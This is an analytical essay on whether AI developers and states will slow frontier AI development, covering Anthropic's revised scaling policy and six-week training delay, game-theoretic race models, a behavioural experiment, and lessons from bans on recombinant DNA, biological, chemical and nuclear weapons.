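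Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders think it did, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest retreat to a pledge it would not have kept. The new policy also includes regular public reports on risk and keeps existing safeguards. Still, Williams and Freund accept that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else.

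Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals pressed on. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had been tested. For anyone who had relied on the promise, rewriting it was no better than breaking it. The company's board can change the policy at any time after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission, and no outsider can hold the company to the earlier version.

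Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still commits the company to delay under two conditions. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay for as long as it needs to match them. Neither commitment covers the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

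Anthropic also decides whether it has reached the threshold. One way to reach it is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automated research. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. Anthropic still may not have reached the threshold, because the policy refers to overall capabilities and to a baseline without much help from AI. The result could depend heavily on which measure the company chooses.

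### The calls for pacing and the six-week delay

While companies were weakening their promises to stop, many of their employees were becoming more worried. In July 2026, staff at frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* counted 1,224 signatories a day after publication. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the total later passed 1,300 and that OpenAI and Anthropic both voiced support. The employees wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to use it, and they said competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

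In September, Dario Amodei went further and called for slower progress in an essay. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among developers in democracies, and eventually an agreement that included China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed the proposal. Later that month, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

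The outside auditor fixes part of the problem with the 2023 commitments, which had no check at all. But the accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the evaluators have so far not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

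In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had taken some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company was moving well over a hundred people to this work and holding some models back from general release, though smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

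Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model counts against the view that no company will ever slow down unless its rivals do. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He has said that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of its lead by doing so.

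A delay can be expensive for one company yet gain the world very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept it up as automation accelerated, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

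Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm its estimates, and all such numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can speed up research. But Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the calculated delay falls too far short of that for small errors to explain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

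Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a delay has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, that nobody will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Such secrecy matters to competitors as well as critics. In the mathematical model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms find it harder to sustain mutual restraint when they can hide their latest capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had responded to earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic by asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The best evidence outsiders have of the November delay is a filing Anthropic made in October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining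 by more than a month, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal penalties.

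## Why do developers and states race towards something they fear?

Anthropic argues against pausing alone on the grounds that less careful rivals would carry on. This argument is common among developers who fear superintelligence, and governments reason similarly about other countries. Whether it is sound depends on what each side wants, what it knows about the others and how they would react if it held back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets researchers vary these assumptions one at a time.

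### How competition wears down safety

Much of the later work draws on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

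A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, reflects how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping rarely changes who wins.

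Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. Against this, the team has made a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

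se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) is at least 1, where μ is the importance of skill, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity and falls as skill matters more.

The surprising result concerns information. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

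| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risks. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a strong runner-up close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and its safety level falls to its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. Making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is low and skill matters little, but in this model teams are always safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own.

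This result is a warning against publishing capabilities without also limiting what teams do with the knowledge. Inspection of AI projects could also reveal to rivals how close they are to each other, but the result is not an argument against monitoring in general, because each team in the model chooses only once and all choose at the same time. No team can see a rival holding back and respond by doing the same, and making that possible is one of the main purposes of inspection.

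A second assumption, full enmity, matters more. It means that a team considers defeat as bad as disaster. Most people who fear extinction would reject that view, and rejecting it can change the kind of game the players are in.

### One race, two games

Advocates of racing usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view with payoffs for two countries, A and B. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

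| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The 4 represents a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one country dominate all the others. In 2024 a US commission on relations with China advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

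Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong, and after several corrections they arrive at a different table:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. A now does best to hold back if the other country does, but it still does best to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

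Three payoffs differ between the tables. The value of both countries racing falls from 2 to 1, because haste makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. This change alone would not end the prisoner's dilemma, since A would still do better by racing, getting 4 rather than 3 if B holds back and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the country in the lead may still fail to dominate. Its lead may be too small or too brief, rivals can steal its model's weights, and it may lose control of its AI. The value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because the countries can work together to reduce the risks.

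The last two changes turn one game into the other because they make mutual restraint better than winning alone. Governments therefore have to believe not only that an all-out race would be dangerous, but also that superintelligence would be a bad bet even for a country that built it with no rival close behind.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how fear of disaster can produce this belief. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, except that any race, even by one country, has a probability q of ending in a disaster that gives both countries a payoff of −10. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q. This is less than 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, once q exceeds about 7%. At q = 10%, the expected payoff from racing alone is 2.6 and the game is a stag hunt.

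But if B is racing anyway, A faces the risk of disaster whether or not it races. Its expected payoff is −1 if it holds back and 0.8 if it races, so it still races. Greater fear makes a joint halt more attractive but gives neither country a reason to halt alone. The exception is when a second racer makes disaster much more likely. If A's entry raised the probability of disaster from 10% to more than 25%, A would do better to stay out even while B raced.

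Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A government that starts racing because it thinks a race is inevitable may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless. In July 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between countries, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many frontier models were openly available.

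### How bad would losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) calculates when one game becomes the other. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause or to race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1.

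If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × Q − 1.

Here r is the risk from racing (0.15), σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and Q is the probability that the rival would win if both states did the same thing. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), the states are evenly matched (Q = 0.5) and σ is 0.1. Two rivals could then keep to a mutual pause if each thought a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. A similar formula gives a threshold of about 8.9 for pausing even if the rival races. Below 1.6 both states race, above 8.9 both pause, and in between they are in a stag hunt, where each should pause only if the other does.

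An uneven race is harder to stop. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time, it accepts a mutual pause, but the trailing state joins only if C exceeds about 3.6. At C = 3, the leader pauses and the trailing state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". A ban that suits the leading country may therefore need the most enforcement against the country in second place.

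These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks human extinction is many times worse than defeat by a foreign power. They depend on the 15% risk figure less than one might expect. With a risk of 2%, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to only about 3.5, because a state that takes less risk in this model also gains less speed.

If the thresholds are so low, racing may persist because governments don't believe in the danger, or because they believe in it but distrust each other. Roussel and colleagues argue that belief is growing, but their examples of government action, such as the safety summits and the new AI safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024 and required little of the participants. They also acknowledge that a state is not a single rational player. An American president who faces an election within four years may prefer a visible lead before the vote to making the world safer in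 the long run.

### Does stopping make a rival stop?

A bleaker result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025. Two players are about to deploy an AI worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both players suffer a disaster of size D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

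- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first beats going second whenever V is greater than I/π, whatever the size of D. But the leader expects a net gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it rush to deploy something that they expect to leave them worse off. With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, the region runs from 2 to 12. If D rises to 100, it runs from 2 to 102, so a greater danger doesn't slow the players and widens the range in which they act against their own interests.

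Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that decides against a first strike can normally expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody, because the rival's unsafe AI would be just as deadly. Fear can even speed up the race. A player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) by going first, so the players most worried about disaster can be the most eager to lead. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would serve as a useful warning, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

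The mathematics is simple and correct, but it compares only going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Tan justifies this by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. In the stag hunt above, this amounts to assuming that B races, in which case A's best reply is to race as well. Tan contrasts this with a model from the research organisation RAND, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether a player who stops can still influence what the other does.

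Hassabis and Amodei would both welcome a joint pause, but Amodei said in January 2026 that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh start from this remark in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes coordination hard. In their model, two firms develop their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Each advance of the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and the profits continue.

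If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends in time to leave some chance of survival. The firms stop at the latest when the proportional growth in profit from developing alone no longer exceeds the rate of disaster risk. At that point, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. One firm's stopping therefore leads the other to stop, a possibility Tan rules out. The firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would, and usually further.

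The outcome can be much worse if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped. Neither firm then gains enough by stopping first, and a race that continues until disaster strikes becomes self-sustaining. Faster detection prevents this but creates a milder problem, because each firm prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. The technology then overshoots the safe-information limit by an amount at most proportional to the average delay.

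Trust matters as well as speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what they expect. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse before a larger one makes them better, because it first reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other.

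*Racing to Ruin* qualifies the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information about rivals is dangerous. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are just before making a single irrevocable choice, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond. An inspection system should therefore report quickly on conduct and reveal no more about capabilities than it needs to.

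### When firms can pace themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. Two firms that pace themselves perfectly advance side by side at speed g and run no risk.

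If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is intermediate, both are equilibria. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. Firms can therefore pace themselves without government if the danger is great enough, each can see what the other is doing and, in the intermediate range, each expects the other to hold back.

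How great the danger must be is less reassuring. Two firms that start level with safety research prefer joint pacing to joint racing only if the disaster rate they would face by racing is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β),

where α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both develop at full speed. As an illustration, suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Pacing then gives up about 5 percentage points of growth a year, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries a disaster risk of about 5% a year. Over ten years, that adds up to a probability of roughly 40%.

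No government would knowingly accept such a risk to its population. The firms accept it because in this model a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about harm to others, and the founders of several AI companies say they do. Even so, a wide range of risks is probably too small to restrain firms but far too large for the public. Within that range, the case for government intervention holds even if companies trust each other.

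### How people behave in a simulated race

All these models treat the players as rational. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The study recruited 471 people online and paired them up, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

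The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and a tie split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. In a race of the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, but 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

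The experiment was completed by 340 people, and the main analysis covers 338. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. They chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later. One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test statistics and regressions both support the result given here.

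The more interesting findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full regression models (p = 0.048 and 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had not, the estimated effect of being behind was the reverse.

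In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results cannot show whether people would race towards a shared disaster, which is the case that worries people most. The results do support one assumption behind the stag hunt, that people tend to respond to recklessness with recklessness and to caution with caution. This suggests that a treaty has better prospects if its members begin by complying than if they have already seen each other cheat.

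### What it takes to deter a cheat

Players in a prisoner's dilemma need a reason not to cheat, rather than the assurance about each other that players in a stag hunt need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that enforcement provides this reason by changing what a defector can expect. In the first payoff table above, a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A penalty of more than 2 would make restraint each country's best choice whatever the other did.

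Penalties are seldom certain, however. As an illustration, suppose that a cheat gains G if nobody detects it and suffers a net loss of L if somebody does, which happens with probability p. The cheat can expect (1 − p)G − pL, so cheating does not pay if

L > G(1 − p)/p.

If G = 10, L must exceed 90 when the chance of detection is 0.1, 10 when it is 0.5, and only about 1.1 when it is 0.9. Better detection can therefore make harsh punishment unnecessary, which matters because harsh punishments between states are dangerous to carry out. But detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten and governments punish only half of those caught, p is effectively 0.45, and L must exceed about 12 instead of 1.1.

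The formula also assumes that the punishers can still act once they have found the cheat, which may be false for superintelligence. A country that builds it and keeps control might be able to defeat any sanction or attack. If the country loses control, there may be nobody left to punish or to carry out the punishment. Ordinary penalties would still work after the fact only if the cheat controlled its superintelligence but gained no decisive advantage from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this quite possible, since a small lead may not be enough for domination. But deterrence depends on what the cheat believes, and a government that breaks a treaty to build superintelligence probably expects to gain a decisive advantage.

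Only penalties that arrive before success can then count towards p. Suppose, again for illustration, that inspectors take six months on average to notice a secret project and are equally likely to notice it in any month. Governments then need three more months to impose a penalty. With G = 10, the loss needed to deter the project depends on how quickly it could succeed:

| Time from first violation to success | Chance that a penalty arrives in time | Loss needed to deter |
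|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 97% | 0.3 |
| 12 months | 78% | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 39% | 15 |
| 3 months | 0% | No loss is enough |

A treaty that works while superintelligence takes years to build could fail once AI systems do most of the research and a project needs only months. The gain from cheating is also unlikely to stay at 10. A cheat who expects to dominate the world may value success almost without limit, while others can take away only what the cheat already has.

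A weak penalty does little to deter carelessness when a large prize is close. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an older model in which developers either follow safety rules or ignore them and move s times as fast, at some risk of a personal setback. Developers tend to imitate whoever does best, and a careless developer caught by inspectors loses its income for that round. In a short race with a large final prize, careless developers take over whenever the risk of a setback lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), although everyone would be better off if all were careful. For developers who gain 50% in speed, this range runs from 33% to 78%. The chance of being caught does not affect either limit, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the distant prize, the same inspections do discourage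 carelessness.

Han and colleagues find that regulation is unnecessary above that range, because developers choose safety for their own sake, and harmful below it, because society gains more from speed than it loses from setbacks. The second finding applies poorly to superintelligence. Han and colleagues also report similar results when the racers share the setback, but a setback shared among racers is different from one that harms all of humanity.

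One way to impose a penalty in time is to collect the money in advance. Tan proposes that developers place a large deposit with an independent custodian and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate, even if no harm results. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to equal 2D, twice the harm that a catastrophe would do to each player. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this, and that even a developer with a large deposit at stake might accept losing it in exchange for total dominance. The scheme also wouldn't constrain non-parties or secret projects.

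Another way is to make cheating less rewarding, since a smaller G lowers the penalty needed at every level of detection. Tan suggests a binding promise that whoever succeeds will share the proceeds. In the earlier example with D = 10, the follower would need about 45% of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. But a winner powerful enough to ignore sanctions could also refuse to share, so its rivals have reason to believe the promise only if something other than the winner's goodwill guarantees it.

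The remaining possibility is to stop the project before it succeeds, by cutting off its chips or, in more extreme proposals, by sabotage or force. Timing is a problem here too. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race in its early years, when each side can see that the other is far from the goal. Near the end, a trailing country could see from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, which could provoke a breakout, a rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Countries would then be under the most pressure to cheat when the other parties had the least time to respond.

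## Did earlier bans on dangerous technologies work through norms or through coercion?

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. No other country has left the treaty since it took effect in 1970. The remaining members may have held back on principle, because they feared penalties, or because they never wanted a bomb. Three other attempts at restraint help to distinguish these explanations, because each relied on a different mix of norms and penalties.

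| | Recombinant DNA pause (1974–75) | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | NPT (1970) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could build it** | A few specialist laboratories | States with skilled microbiologists | States with a chemical industry | Dozens of states, given enriched uranium or plutonium |
| **Visibility** | High, since scientists publish | Low, since the work resembles medical research | High for large stockpiles, low for small ones | High for most plants, though inspectors have missed some |
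| **Value to a cheat** | Scientific credit, later patents | A secret weapon of uncertain use | A means of terror and assassination | Lasting protection from attack |
| **Inspection** | None, then oversight by a funder | None | Routine visits and challenge inspections | Routine visits, stricter since the 1990s |
| **Penalties** | Disapproval, then loss of grants | None laid down | Loss of votes; sanctions by individual states | Sanctions or attack by individual states |
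| **Result** | Scientists kept to it | The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale | Members destroyed their declared stockpiles, but Syria and Russia broke it | Nine nuclear states, where Kennedy feared 15 to 25 |

### The pause that biologists kept

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, which produces recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer, and the laboratory dropped the plan. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* genes for resistance to an antibiotic.

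In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could enter bacteria (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict guidelines.

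The pause was easy to keep. It covered a narrow set of experiments and was in place for seven months before the meeting. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who helped develop the technique and could most easily have carried on, signed the letter. The scientists also had reason to fear that politicians would act if they did not. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the participants had a stake in setting the rules themselves.

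Restraint depended on conscience alone for only two years before the norm also carried a penalty. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines that set a containment level for each experiment. The strictest level required airlocks and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

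Even then, rivalry strained scientists' restraint. Some European biologists suspected that the Americans were protecting their lead by discouraging others from taking up the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified in early 1977, when researchers were racing to clone the insulin gene. Its scientists kept working with the results after discovering the mistake, but eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university thought it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer's new company, Genentech, legally avoided the NIH guidelines by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover.

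These lapses did no known harm, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. But the norm was never tested for long, because the danger turned out to be small and the NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978, before the commercial rewards had grown very large. Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes, in which people have money at stake or disagree about basic values. The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had settled the matter before a determined opposition could form.

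### A ban without inspectors

While American biologists were debating containment, the Soviet Union was trying to use genetic engineering to make weapons, in breach of a treaty it had helped write.

In July 1969, Britain proposed a draft treaty that would ban biological weapons worldwide, prohibit research on them and provide for on-site inspections. President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November. The United States and the Soviet Union removed the research ban and the inspections when they negotiated the final text, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, took effect in March 1975. It now has 188 parties and still has no provisions for verification.

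The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history until at least 1992. Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, managed a secret part of it code-named Ferment, which aimed to create disease strains that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Civilian work was a good disguise because vaccine and weapons research need similar people and equipment. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so other governments had no right to look inside the facilities.

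The lack of inspection may also have encouraged the Soviet Union to cheat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, found that American intelligence had spread false stories suggesting that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they believed these stories. The deception cannot explain the whole programme, which dated from the 1920s, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as reinforcing a suspicion that Soviet leaders already held. Still, inspections help an honest state in a stag hunt by letting it prove that it is complying, and visits to American laboratories would have given Soviet leaders some evidence against their suspicion.

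Imperiale and Casadevall take a more favourable view of the convention, because nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another in fifty years. The norm may deserve some of the credit, but generals also had practical reasons to avoid biological weapons, which act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops. The Soviet case also shows that a government can respect a norm against using a weapon while breaking the rule against making it.

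### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 parties to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction and inspects civilian chemical plants. It can also carry out challenge inspections, in which one member asks it to investigate a suspicious site in another. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of international security agreements, describes such powers as crucial to the effectiveness of treaties. The OPCW has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, and the Biological Weapons Convention has achieved nothing comparable.

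The chemical weapons ban has worked less well on weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, under Western pressure after reports of poison gas attacks, and declared 26 sites. By the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad kept some weapons back and went on using them. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension had no visible effect on Assad, who was fighting for survival.

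The hidden weapons came to light only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that a UN official told the Security Council in January that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in the programme. OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July, and inspectors verified in August that 42 munitions had been destroyed.

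Without pressure, Assad would probably have kept Syria's whole stockpile. But the pressure secured only the weapons he chose to declare. Inspectors strongly suspected he was hiding more, yet for a decade he faced no penalty strong enough to make him reveal it.

Russia's violations raise a harder problem, because it is a nuclear power with a veto on the UN Security Council. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It blamed Russian operatives for a 2018 attack in England with the nerve agent Novichok, which led to the death of a bystander, Dawn Sturgess. It also accused Russian forces of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Britain is an ally of Ukraine and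 was still asking the OPCW to independently identify those responsible, but the OPCW has confirmed that the Ukrainian investigation behind the latest accusation met OPCW standards.

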